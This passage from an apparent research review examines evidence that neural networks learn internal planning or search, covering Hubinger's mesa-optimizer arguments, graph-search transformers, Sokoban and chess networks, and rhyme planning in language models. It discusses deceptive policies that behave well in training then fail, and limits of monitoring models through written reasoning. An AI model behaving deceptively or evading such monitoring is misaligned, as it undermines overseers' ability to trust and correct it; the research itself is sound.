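In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues expected penalties on running time to disfavour mesa-optimizers, because such penalties favour working things out during training. They also speculated that among the boolean circuits (loop-free arrangements of simple logic gates) that solve a given problem, neither the one with the fewest gates nor the one with the least depth is ever a mesa-optimizer.

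They called a time penalty "a double-edged sword" because, if a mesa-optimizer arises anyway, the penalty favours one whose objective is quick to pursue, even if that objective is only a rough proxy for the base objective. They give the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, it would have to work out that doing so slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain doesn't need this reasoning, but its objective can differ from evolution's.

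Hubinger's post *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* asks whether selecting for speed could at least prevent deception, in which a model behaves well during training and then fails harmfully. It argues that speed offers no guarantee:

1. Take a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit that performs well enough first searches for a policy and then runs it. For example, each task might supply some labelled images and ask for the label of a new one, and the circuit might train a small model on the spot.
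2. Suppose that on at least one of these tasks the search returns a deceptive policy.
3. Combine the tasks into one large task that starts in any of them.
4. A circuit performs well enough on the combined task exactly when it performs well enough on the original set. The smallest circuit is therefore the same one, and it sometimes runs a deceptive policy.

This can happen because the fastest search does not necessarily find the fastest policy. The circuit as a whole has no wasted gates, but the policy it finds may spend time on deception.

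The argument assumes that search is the most efficient solution to some set of tasks. One commenter noted that the proof doesn't use this assumption and would work for any smallest circuit that was deceptive on one task in the set. The assumption makes such a circuit plausible. Another commenter doubted the assumption, because a circuit that already contained the result of the search would be faster than one that had to do the search.

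Hubinger answered that stored results take up more room as the number of tasks grows, while a learning procedure need not. For example, it is hard to see what would beat gradient descent at finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The commenter agreed that a table would fail if the inputs were unlimited, but still expected a set of very good heuristics to be faster than search. The post and the 2019 conjecture therefore reach opposite conclusions because they differ on whether search is the fastest method for varied tasks. Neither describes ordinary training very well, because gradient descent does not optimise for a small number of gates.

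### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

Graphs are a good test of how much search fits into a forward pass because researchers can control how many steps ahead the network has to look. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the junctions and corridors of a maze.

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer on trees with 16 nodes. The input lists the tree's edges in random order, then gives a goal and the root. The network writes the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right on 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

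The network works backwards from the goal. Its first layer attaches to each node the name of that node's parent. Each later layer can then look up the current node's parent, so the network climbs one level per layer towards the root, or five levels in all. To test this, the researchers replaced the output of one layer's attention component with its output on a different tree that had the same node at that level. If the component only finds that node, the swap should not hurt performance, and the network did keep nearly all of it on paths of up to five steps.

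For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores the results at positions in the text that it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins overlapping stretches. When this isn't enough, it falls back on a heuristic that favours the current node's children that are not dead ends.

This is strong evidence for an internal procedure that works out several future steps, but weaker evidence for search. Each node in a tree has only one parent, so a network that works backward from the goal never has to choose between routes.

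### Graphs with real choices

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained networks to name the next node on a path from a start to a goal, using graphs in which a node can have several incoming and several outgoing edges. Most randomly generated graphs of this type need only one or two steps of look-ahead, and a network trained on them did badly when the goal was further away. The researchers therefore built a training set in which all distances were equally common and simple heuristics did not work. A six-layer network trained on 883 million examples from this set solved almost every new problem, on graphs with up to 41 nodes.

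The network's method resembles the doubling in the maze calculation. For every node in parallel, it keeps a set of the nodes reachable from that node. If node 1 leads to node 3, and node 3 leads to node 5, the next layer can add node 5 to the set for node 1. Merging whole sets can double their size at each layer. This is closer to search than climbing a tree is, because the network can pick a neighbour of the start based on whether the goal is reachable from it.

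Networks learned the method less often as the graphs grew. Among eight-layer networks, trained with 14 random seeds for each graph size, the share that learned the task fell almost to zero. Larger networks did not noticeably help. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, a network's size had no clear relationship to the amount of training it needed.

Training cases that are too hard can even teach the wrong method. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied the simpler question of whether two nodes are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can answer it if no two connected nodes are more than 3^L steps apart, which is nine steps for two layers. A standard two-layer transformer trained on random 20-node graphs was almost perfect on similar graphs. But it got almost none completely right when the graphs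 were two separate chains of ten nodes, even though connected nodes in those graphs are at most nine steps apart.

The cause was training graphs in which some connected nodes were too far apart for two layers to trace the path between them. Training on these graphs strengthened a heuristic instead, roughly that two nodes with many edges each are probably connected. When Ye and colleagues removed these graphs, the network learned the exact method and handled the chains. This complicates the argument from diverse environments, because harder and more varied tasks may favour search only while the network has enough layers to carry it out.

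### Proof that transformers can learn graph search

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, study depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches the goal or a dead end, then backs up and tries another. Their transformers write out every move. They proved that, for any k of at least 3, some setting of the weights lets a k-layer transformer look ahead

1 + 2^(k−3)

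steps before each move. If the goal is within that distance through some unvisited node, the network heads for it, and otherwise it continues the ordinary search. The table compares this with the other two methods. They solve different tasks, so it shows mainly how quickly reach can grow with depth.

| Layers | Climbing one level per layer | Look-ahead in depth-first search | Checking whether nodes are connected |
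|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 steps | 2 steps | 27 steps |
| 6 | 5 | 9 | 729 |
| 10 | 9 | 129 | 59,049 |

The formula says what weights could do, and Ma and Sojoudi did not prove that training finds them. Their result about learning covers a two-layer transformer without the extra look-ahead, and it makes strong assumptions:

- All the training graphs have the same shape, a short chain leading to a node with several children. Only the names of the nodes change, and every renaming is equally likely.
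- The training text records a correct search step by step, including each return from a dead end.
- The first layer is fixed in advance. Training adjusts only the weights that decide where the second layer's two attention components look, starting from specially chosen small values.

Under these conditions, gradient descent trains a network to make valid moves on every directed graph with the same number of nodes, including graphs with shapes absent from the training data. This is good evidence that small steps can reach a search procedure, but the training data demonstrate the procedure. The compression argument depends on training finding search when it rewards only the result.

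Look-ahead also takes memory. In the construction, the number of activations at each position grows in proportion to the number of nodes, because the network has to record which nodes are reachable. That is practical for a graph of 41 nodes. But a game with 30 legal moves in every position has about 2 × 10¹³ sequences of nine moves. No network could record them all, so a network with any number of layers would need heuristics to choose a few sequences to examine.

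### When training rewards only the answer

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested the harder case. Several branches of equal length lead away from a start node, and the model has to name the first node on the branch that ends at the goal. Nothing near the start shows which branch is correct. The model must answer immediately, and training rewards only the correct final answer.

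A small eight-layer transformer learned to look three steps ahead but failed at four, and adding layers did not help. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, which are much larger, reached five steps. GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model that the researchers could test but not fine-tune, reached seven when given examples in its input. Each figure is the largest number of steps at which the model did reliably better than guessing, and newer models may reach further. Hanna and Ameisen found that larger models were better at the weaker kind of unwritten planning, in which a model prepares for a later word.

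The small transformer was deep enough for more than three steps, since Saparov and colleagues' networks searched much further ahead with fewer layers. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Saparov and colleagues mixed easy and hard problems, so a network could learn a short search and then extend it. In the newer experiment, each model trained on a single depth, and training did not reward a partly correct method. Each model first learned to output any neighbour of the starting node. After that, the small transformer either found the full method or memorised its training graphs.

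Further results support this explanation. Models trained on shallower problems could solve some with up to eight steps, although training directly on six, seven or eight steps never produced better results than guessing. When the researchers taught the small transformer to write out its steps and then gradually removed them, it learned to look six steps ahead on graphs with two branches. This fits the concern of Hubinger and colleagues that training can reach a search procedure only if performance improves along the way. Realistic environments usually mix easy and hard cases, so these failures may overstate the difficulty of learning to search.

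### Running the same weights again

A recurrent network doesn't need separate weights for each step of a loop, because it runs the same weights at every step and passes its activations to the next. Bush and colleagues found planning in game-playing networks of this kind. A looped transformer similarly sends its activations through the same block of layers several times. According to *There Is No Free Loop* (2026), a small block looped many times nearly matches an ordinary transformer of the same total depth on artificial reasoning tasks, if it is trained with the loop from the start.

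In the maze calculation, the network now stores the 100 bits for a round only once. The program takes 2,100 bits for a route of any length, so it is shorter than the list for routes of more than 2,100 junctions, almost as in the original argument. However, looping does not make the search faster, because sharing weights "saves parameters but not computation" (*There Is No Free Loop*). *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) gives the example of Huginn-3.5B, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters that can run up to 50 loops. With 50 loops, it uses about as much computation as a model with 50 billion parameters.

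Language models can also reuse their weights by writing text. Each token a model writes becomes part of its next input, and all the layers run again. A ten-layer model that writes 100 tokens can therefore carry out up to 1,000 layers of computation in sequence. The text serves as memory too, such as a list of the nodes already visited. In Xu and colleagues' task, after 20 training updates, models that learned to write out the route from the goal back to the start could handle 20 steps, the most the researchers tried.

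When Saparov and colleagues let networks write out their search steps, three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, but the task still became harder to learn as the graphs grew. The network has to choose each move in a single forward pass, and a larger graph gives it more edges and visited nodes to check.

Vendrov's objection is much weaker for models that reason in text, because the loop takes few weights and a model can spend more time on harder problems. But if developers penalise long answers, they restore some of the pressure that Hubinger and colleagues described to work things out in advance.

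Search in text also differs from search inside a forward pass in two ways that matter for safety. First, people can read it, at least if the text reflects what the model is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that long sequences of reasoning in a transformer have to pass through the written text, which gives developers a chance to notice harmful intentions. Second, the goal can come from the prompt, so the model does not need to store an objective in its weights.

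A model can search through the moves it writes without searching internally. In every forward pass, Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer transformer applies the same rule, which is to go to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and otherwise go back. A researcher who examined a single pass would find no comparison of routes, even though the moves the model writes add up to a complete search.

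## Planning found inside game-playing networks and language models

Supporting the compression argument requires cases in which a network develops an internal planner while training rewards only results. The best-studied candidate is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible to finish.

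### Extra thinking time in Sokoban

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 900,000 computer-generated levels by ordinary reinforcement learning. The network had no simulator of the game and no built-in planning algorithm. It ran its three layers three times before each move and carried its activations over to the next move. It solved 99% of new levels, compared with 56% for a network whose design copies a planning algorithm. It also did well on levels with seven boxes, although it had trained on levels with four.

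The researchers then made trained networks wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level. Nothing on the board changed during the wait, but the networks solved about 5% more levels from a harder set. This behavioural evidence doesn't prove that the networks plan, because a heuristic that spreads information about walls across the board one square at a time would also benefit from a wait.

### Plans that probes can read

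Bush and colleagues examined the internals of a network with the same design. For each square, one probe predicts in which direction, if any, the player will next push a box off that square. Another predicts the direction from which the player will next step onto it. Each probe receives the activations for a single square and has only 160 parameters, so it has little room to work out a plan by itself. These probes did far better than probes given the raw board. Combined, their predictions usually form connected paths from the boxes to the targets.

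To test whether the network uses these paths, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" along the short route and its direction for the first step of the long route, then counted how often the network solved the level by the long route. The figures in brackets are for random directions of similar size.

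| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| A box's | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

This is strong evidence that the network represents future moves and acts on them. However, the levels were simple, and the researchers created the 200 levels of each kind by rotating and mirroring only 25 hand-made designs.

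The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples. In one, the probes first show an obvious but blocked route for a box, and a few steps later a longer route that works. In another, the planned pairing of boxes and targets changes.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on hard levels, where pushing each box to a target as soon as possible often fails. Their probe predicted over 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance. When they edited the activations to change the direction of a push, the network followed the edit 49% of the time on average. Many of the failed edits were for pushes that would have jammed a box against a wall. When success with any of the three alternative directions was enough, the figure rose to about 83%.

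The researchers also found that the network often walks in circles near the start of a level, although every step reduces its reward. The probed plan improved about 60% faster per step while the network was circling than at other times. When the researchers forced the network to wait six steps before moving, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. The network can do only a fixed amount of computation before each move, and training had apparently taught it to gain more computing time by pacing.

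Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They found no representation of how good each plan was. The levels that needed more thinking time were also not the ones on which A\* has to examine more positions. They saw plans change over time, but had no evidence that the network held two plans at once and compared them.

### How the network builds a plan

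Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found some of that missing evidence in the same network. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they examined the network's 96 channels, each a sheet of activations with one value per square of the board. They identified 59 path channels, which store future moves. For example, a high value in a "right" channel means the player will push a box right from that square. When the researchers wiped the path channels' memory of earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 58%, compared with 11% for the other 37 channels.

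The weights between the channels show roughly how the network builds a path:

1. It marks short pieces of path next to the boxes and targets.
2. It extends each piece by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Small grids of weights called plan-extension kernels do this. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so paths mostly turn when something blocks them.
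3. Walls and other obstacles add negative values. The same kernels carry these values back along the path and erase it, which lets another path grow.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

The researchers tested the last two steps by intervening. On a level with two equally good routes, both routes appeared in the channels at first, and then one faded. When they removed the weights that make directions compete, both stayed active. To test how paths are erased, they changed the negative value at an obstacle to a positive one. This preserved the path in 85% of cases for moves more than about ten steps away, and in 49% for nearer moves.

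Each layer applies the same weights to every square on every pass, so the network needs only a few copies of this loop, however long the path is. In this respect it is much like the short path-finding program in Hubinger and colleagues' maze example, but it is less general than a program. The network was trained on boards ten squares wide, and on a 40-by-40 board its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares. It could solve winding corridors on boards up to 15 squares wide, or up to 25 when the researchers multiplied the weights that update the plan by 1.2. Larger increases sometimes made the plan chaotic.

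Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, and that its objective differs slightly from the reward. The reward penalises every step, so shorter routes earn more. The path channels don't measure length, but a short route usually wins because its two ends meet sooner. To separate route length from how soon the ends meet, the researchers started the network with a 13-square route and a 7-square route already drawn in, each missing two squares. The network completed both and took the longer one.

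Whether this is search depends on the definition. The network generates several partial routes, drops those that hit obstacles and keeps one of the rest, which fits the middle definition of considering candidates and returning a good one. But it chooses among them by a race between activations, and nobody has found a separate estimate of where each route leads. Hubinger and colleagues require a mesa-optimizer to have an explicitly represented objective, and much of this network's preference for short routes lies in how fast paths grow. Calling it a planner therefore seems safe, but calling it a mesa-optimizer is more debatable. The researchers also can't explain why moving the player or an obstacle by one square sometimes changes the plan, or how the network decides when to switch between boxes.

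### When the planner appeared

The planning machinery formed early in training. Taufeeque and colleagues used saved copies of the network to track the weights that make directions compete. The pattern in these weights was absent for the first 10 million of 2 billion training steps and complete by about 19 million. The weights grew stronger afterwards, but the pattern stayed the same. Four more networks, trained from other random seeds, ended up with similar channels and kernels.

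Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network after every million steps for the first 50 million. The better the probes could read a plan from a copy, the more extra levels that copy solved when given thinking time. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also found that most of the benefit from thinking time appeared early, within 70 million steps. After 200 million steps, the benefit held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. They suspect the network was learning better heuristics for when to think.

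This doesn't look like grokking. The typical training level takes 30 steps to solve, and a failed attempt takes longer, so 19 million steps amount to roughly 630,000 games at most, fewer than the 900,000 training levels. The network can't have memorised many levels that it had seen once or not at all, so a planner had little to replace except heuristics.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Sokoban networks are small, with about a million parameters, and researchers chose the game because it seems to need planning. Leela Chess Zero, by contrast, is a working chess engine. Its network normally guides a search program, but Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone, which chooses a move in one forward pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It handles each of the 64 squares as a language model handles a token,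 so researchers can look for information about a move at the squares involved in it.

They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. Each has one winning line of at least three moves, counting both players, so the third move is Leela's own next move after the opponent's reply. All three of their tests pointed to that move:

- Patching. They replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered board. Doing this to the square where the third move lands lowered the odds of the right first move by enough to take its probability from 50% to 13%. For the most important of the unrelated squares, the average effect would take it from 50% to about 37%.
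- Cutting a connection. One attention head (a unit that moves information between squares) often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting that single connection to zero in one forward pass had a large effect in more than 10% of puzzles. It mattered much more than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together.
- Probing. A simple probe identified the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

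Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. For instance, if the third move is a rook move, the "rook heads" seem to compute what the rook would do from its new square. Blocking these heads at that square greatly reduced the odds of the right move in 60% of puzzles.

These results, from both probes and interventions, meet the standard for look-ahead along one line of play. They are less informative about chess in general. The puzzles were hard by design, and in 83% of them the opponent's reply landed on the same square as Leela's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares different lines.

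Cruz tested this on 609 positions with two roughly equal first moves, each leading to its own line. Disrupting the third move of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move. This would be expected if Leela compared the two lines, although the effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single best line.

Cruz also studied later moves. Patching the square of the fifth move affected the first move in most groups of puzzles, and a probe could still detect the seventh move, though with low accuracy. The connection that carries information back from the third move sometimes does the same for the fifth and seventh. Whether it does depends on how the moves' squares relate to each other, and much less on how far ahead the move is. A mechanism reused across depths is more like an algorithm than a separate trick for each depth would be. However, Cruz found that different heads were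 involved in positions that lead to checkmate, and couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a strong chess network would have to learn something like a tree search, and the evidence from Leela partly supports this. Leela uses future moves and probably considers more than one line of play, but nobody has shown that it explores a tree or found the values it would assign to different lines.

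### Correct calculations that don't decide the move

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, by Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, examines puzzles that Leela gets wrong. The researchers switched off the later layers one by one to see which move the network would make at each stage. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, nearly half of which end in checkmate.

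Leela still seemed to look ahead in these positions. The square of the third move mattered, and probes identified the move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. The change came in the last layers, which favour cautious play. Most forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. Yet the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning rated the position after the right move higher in 97% of these puzzles.

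To test whether caution was the cause, the researchers shifted the activations late in the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, the success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 newly missed. Random shifts helped much less.

The training objective did not cause the mistake either. Leela's policy learns from the results of a search, and when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it favoured the right move in 99.4% of them. The cautious habits presumably work well in ordinary games and carry over to positions where they don't.

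This result complicates both sides' positions in the dispute over heuristics. The network contains working look-ahead, so it isn't only a collection of rules about the present position. But heuristics can override the look-ahead, so finding a planning circuit isn't enough to predict what the network will do.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

To write a rhyming couplet, a language model must end the second line with a rhyme and choose earlier words that lead to it. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes such couplets. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the model represents its goal in advance and uses it to shape the words in between. If the first line ended in "night", for example, the model might represent "light" at the line break and then choose words that lead sensibly to it.

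This satisfies Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning, but on the stricter scale it is only look-ahead. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) notes that the original study found signs of a planned word in only about half of its poems. Taufeeque and colleagues add that such explanations hold only for the prompts researchers examined, while their own account of the Sokoban network comes from its weights and so applies to every level.

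Studies looking for the same rhyme planning in other models have reached different conclusions. *What's the plan?* (2026) looked for a representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line, and for words in the second line that prepare for it. It reports evidence of such planning across 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

*Planning or Improvisation?* tested small open models and found no plan for the rhyme at the line break. Pushing the activations there towards a different rhyme, at many strengths and across 8,640 generated lines, did not change the rhyme the model chose, but the same push just before the rhyming word did. A push at the line break could almost completely determine the next word, but its effect had vanished six words later, so these models seem to choose the rhyme when they reach it.

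The researchers suggest that planning may begin at some size between 2.6 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Haiku. This would fit Hanna and Ameisen's finding that larger models plan better. It is harder to reconcile with the evidence of planning in models as small as 1 billion parameters, though the two studies may well have measured different things. The negative result depends on a tool that splits activations into separate features. The researchers accept that this tool could miss a plan in a more spread-out form, so it is still unclear whether small models plan.

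### Deliberate preparation or a by-product

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two reasons why probes can often predict later words from a language model's present activations. In pre-caching, the model computes something now that is useful only later. With breadcrumbs, the information that helps predict the next word also happens to help predict later ones. After "The capital of France", information about Paris may be useful for several words, even if the model computed it only to predict the next one.

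"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" tests whether models pre-cache, meaning that they compute information at one position specifically to help with later ones. The alternative, called "breadcrumbs", is that information computed for the current prediction also happens to be useful later. The paper compares ordinary training with "myopic" training, which gives a model no credit at one position for helping with later ones. Myopic training should badly hurt models that rely heavily on pre-caching, but it made little difference for GPT-2, which suggests breadcrumbs. Larger models relied more on pre-caching. Transformers also learned to pre-cache on an artificial task that can't be done without it.

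*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation in a newer model, Gemma 2. The researchers trained a simple predictor to use the model's activations to predict words up to five places ahead. The features that looked most like pre-caching contributed less to these predictions than the features that serve the next word. This is good evidence about ordinary text on average, but it doesn't rule out planning in the rare places where a later word constrains earlier ones, as in a poem.

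How far ahead a language model plans seems to depend heavily on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's computation before each token contains about later tokens. In models that wrote strings from an artificial grammar, the computation was mostly informative about the next few tokens, while in models that had to find paths, it remained informative about tokens much further ahead.

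### Plans in written reasoning

A language model can write out a search in its reasoning without basing its answer on that search. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs the moves that language models consider in their written reasoning and how far ahead each one is. The models searched less deeply than people do. They wrote out some deeper sequences of moves, but a simple model of move choice that ignored those sequences best explained the moves they chose.

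*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports something similar for a language model trained with reinforcement learning on a three-by-three board game. In one case the model chose the best move and wrote out a plan in which that move would force the opponent to block, but the same text described the board wrongly. In another case it claimed that the board had two O's and a single empty square, both false, and still played the best move. The researchers take this as a sign that the model responds to features of the prompt rather than searching from an accurate picture of the board.

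Both results make written plans weaker evidence of planning than they appear to be. They also suggest some caution about relying on a model's written reasoning to monitor it, since a person could read a complete search and learn little about what produced the move. But three-by-three games are a poor test of whether a model needs to plan, because simple rules are enough to play them well.

### What the experiments say about why planning arose

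None of these studies varied a penalty on complexity, such as weight decay, so they can't show that a preference for simple solutions produced the planners. Some did vary the network, the data or the task, which is relevant to other parts of the argument.

Guez and colleagues compared several networks on Sokoban. Their standard network runs three layers three times within each move. A network with nine separate layers learned more slowly at first but reached a similar score, and it solved 94% of harder levels, against 91.5% for the standard network. A network that ran a single layer nine times did worse. Reusing weights evidently isn't enough for good performance, and a network with plenty of capacity can do well with less reuse within each move. A recurrent network without grid-shaped activations solved only 74% of levels and gained nothing from extra thinking time. The match between the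 network's layout and the board may therefore have made planning much easier to learn.

Planning may not require recurrence. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a feedforward network that plays Sokoban, and the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan representation that affects behaviour in another. However, researchers have studied these networks less than recurrent ones, and a plan built up across separate layers is less compact than one that a recurrent loop extends.

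Guez and colleagues also trained networks on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels. This is the closest any Sokoban study comes to testing the argument from diverse environments. With 10,000 levels, the large network's solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, while a smaller network's was 33.5 points lower. With 1,000 levels, networks did worse even on the levels they trained on, perhaps because they had fewer easy levels to learn from first. So variety helped, and the larger network generalised better despite having more room to memorise. But the thinking-time test used only networks from the largest training set, and nobody had yet developed the probes, so the experiment doesn't show whether networks trained on few levels memorised them, learned poor heuristics or planned badly. Repeating it with the probes would directly test whether variety produces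 planners.

The chess results are even less informative about causes. Jenner and colleagues studied a Leela network that was trained on the results of a search by an earlier version of the engine. Its look-ahead might have formed because of that training data, and no one has compared it with an otherwise identical network trained only on game results. The later work found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but traced their cause in only one.

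Myopic training changes what a language model gains from preparing for later tokens, and so does moving from grammar to path-finding tasks. Together, these comparisons suggest that models look ahead when predicting later tokens requires it. The pressure to do so comes from performance, as in Ruthenis's argument about novelty, and would exist without any preference for simplicity.

### Whether the planner's goal can change

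The Sokoban planner handles new targets without retraining because it reads their positions from the board. It also revised its plans when walls appeared or disappeared in the middle of a level. In this sense it can plan for many goals, but each one is to push boxes onto targets. No one has given it a different kind of goal, such as keeping the boxes away from the targets.

Most interventions changed the network's route but not its goal. The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues came closer to changing the goal by editing a representation of which target the network would fill next. These edits worked only 4.6% of the time, or 13.2% under the more generous count, compared with 49% and 83% for edits to the box's path. On present evidence, engineers can redirect the network's plan much more easily than its goal, though the probe may have missed a separate representation of the goal.

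In chess, the shift against caution changed how Leela weighs threats and led it to solve more puzzles, but its goal was still to win. If a chess planner were retargetable, researchers could change one part of it and it would play well toward a new goal, such as losing all its pieces. None of the three chess studies tried this.

Language models are the easiest to redirect, since a new first line calls for a new rhyme. This changes the input, like moving the targets in Sokoban. In the small open models, changing the rhyme by altering the model's internal state worked only just before the rhyming word, when the rest of the line was already written. A model that had planned its rhyme at the line break would have to change the whole line to suit the new ending.

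## The case that networks mostly learn heuristics

Researchers found the clearest examples of planning in networks trained on games that reward it, so those networks may be unusual. The rival view is that most of what trained networks do comes from large collections of heuristics. The argument is that, under gradient descent, a rule that is right slightly more often than chance lowers the loss immediately, so training can add such rules one at a time without first building most of a search procedure.

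The rules don't have to be good individually, because a network can add up their effects. For each possible answer c, the last layer computes a score:

score of c = Σ (strength of rule r on this input) × (what rule r adds to c)

The network then turns the scores into probabilities, and adding to an answer's score multiplies its odds. If three independent rules each multiply the right answer's odds against a rival by ten, together they multiply those odds by 1,000.

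The loss doesn't require the rules to merge into one general procedure. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the right answer. Its slope with respect to that answer's score is −(1 − p), which shrinks in size from 0.5 when p is 0.5 to 0.001 when p is 0.999. So once the rules together get the training cases right, the data provide almost no gradient for replacing them. A simplicity bias could still lead the network to replace them, but in the break-even calculation for mazes, the heuristics stayed shorter than the planner until there were thousands of mazes.

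### Arithmetic by overlapping rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in one forward pass. It uses activation patching to find the parts that matter. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position, and the later layers produce the answer there. This circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance on prompts it answers correctly. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) were enough.

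Most of these neurons follow a recognisable rule about the numbers. One becomes active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. A rough difference between the two numbers is enough for this, without the exact answer. Other neurons respond to remainders, digit patterns, or two equal numbers.

A few such rules can pick out a single answer. In the table, the range from 150 to 180 comes from the real neuron, and the other three rules are invented examples of the same kinds. Each rule adds one point.

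| Candidate | 150 to 180 | 130 to 160 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 4 when divided by 7 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 151 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 159 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

None of the four rules is a method for subtracting, but together they give 158 the highest score. Without the rule for 130 to 160, 158 would still lead by 3 to 2. Without the rule for the last digit, it would tie with 151.

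The real network also keeps most of its accuracy when one rule is removed. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the prompts that rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%. Switching off neurons from several rules that apply to the same prompt did much more damage. Switching off the same number of neurons whose rules don't apply to that prompt did far less. This is good evidence that the rules produce the answers.

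How much of the model's behaviour the rules explain is less clear. The 96% figure is for the whole circuit, whether or not its neurons implement the rules. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one type of rule, but a neuron counted as a match even if the rule covered only 60% of the prompts that activated it most. The model's errors do look like those of a collection of rules. On average, prompts the model got wrong had more neurons with applicable rules than prompts it got right, but those neurons raised the correct answer's score by slightly less.

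### A board assembled from local rules

Nikankin and colleagues point to a similar result from the board game Othello. Players must place each disc so that it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs against another of their own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Researchers had trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of random legal moves, and its top prediction was illegal only about 0.01% of the time. Probes could recover the board from its activations, and editing that representation changed the moves it predicted. The network seemed to have learned a compact model of the game.

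In 2024, researchers studied how the Othello network works out the state of the board. One rule they found was roughly "if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to hold the opponent's discs". This is often true, but it fails when B4 or C4 holds a disc of the other colour. In those cases the network usually reached the right board a few layers later, because other rules outweighed the mistake. The researchers thought the network most likely uses many independent local rules like this one, although they could not rule out a single short algorithm alongside them.

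A network can therefore represent its situation accurately without a general procedure for producing that representation. This weakens one common argument for planning, which is that a network with a good internal model of its world must have learned how that world works.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this kind of understanding with planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999), including in systems it had not seen. Newton's law explains all these orbits with one short formula for the force between two bodies:

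F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict this force, then used a program to search for a formula that summarised its predictions. On five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

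Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. That conclusion may be too strong, because a search for formulas will return one even when the predictions follow no law. The results are better evidence that the network had not learned Newton's law than that it had learned five other laws.

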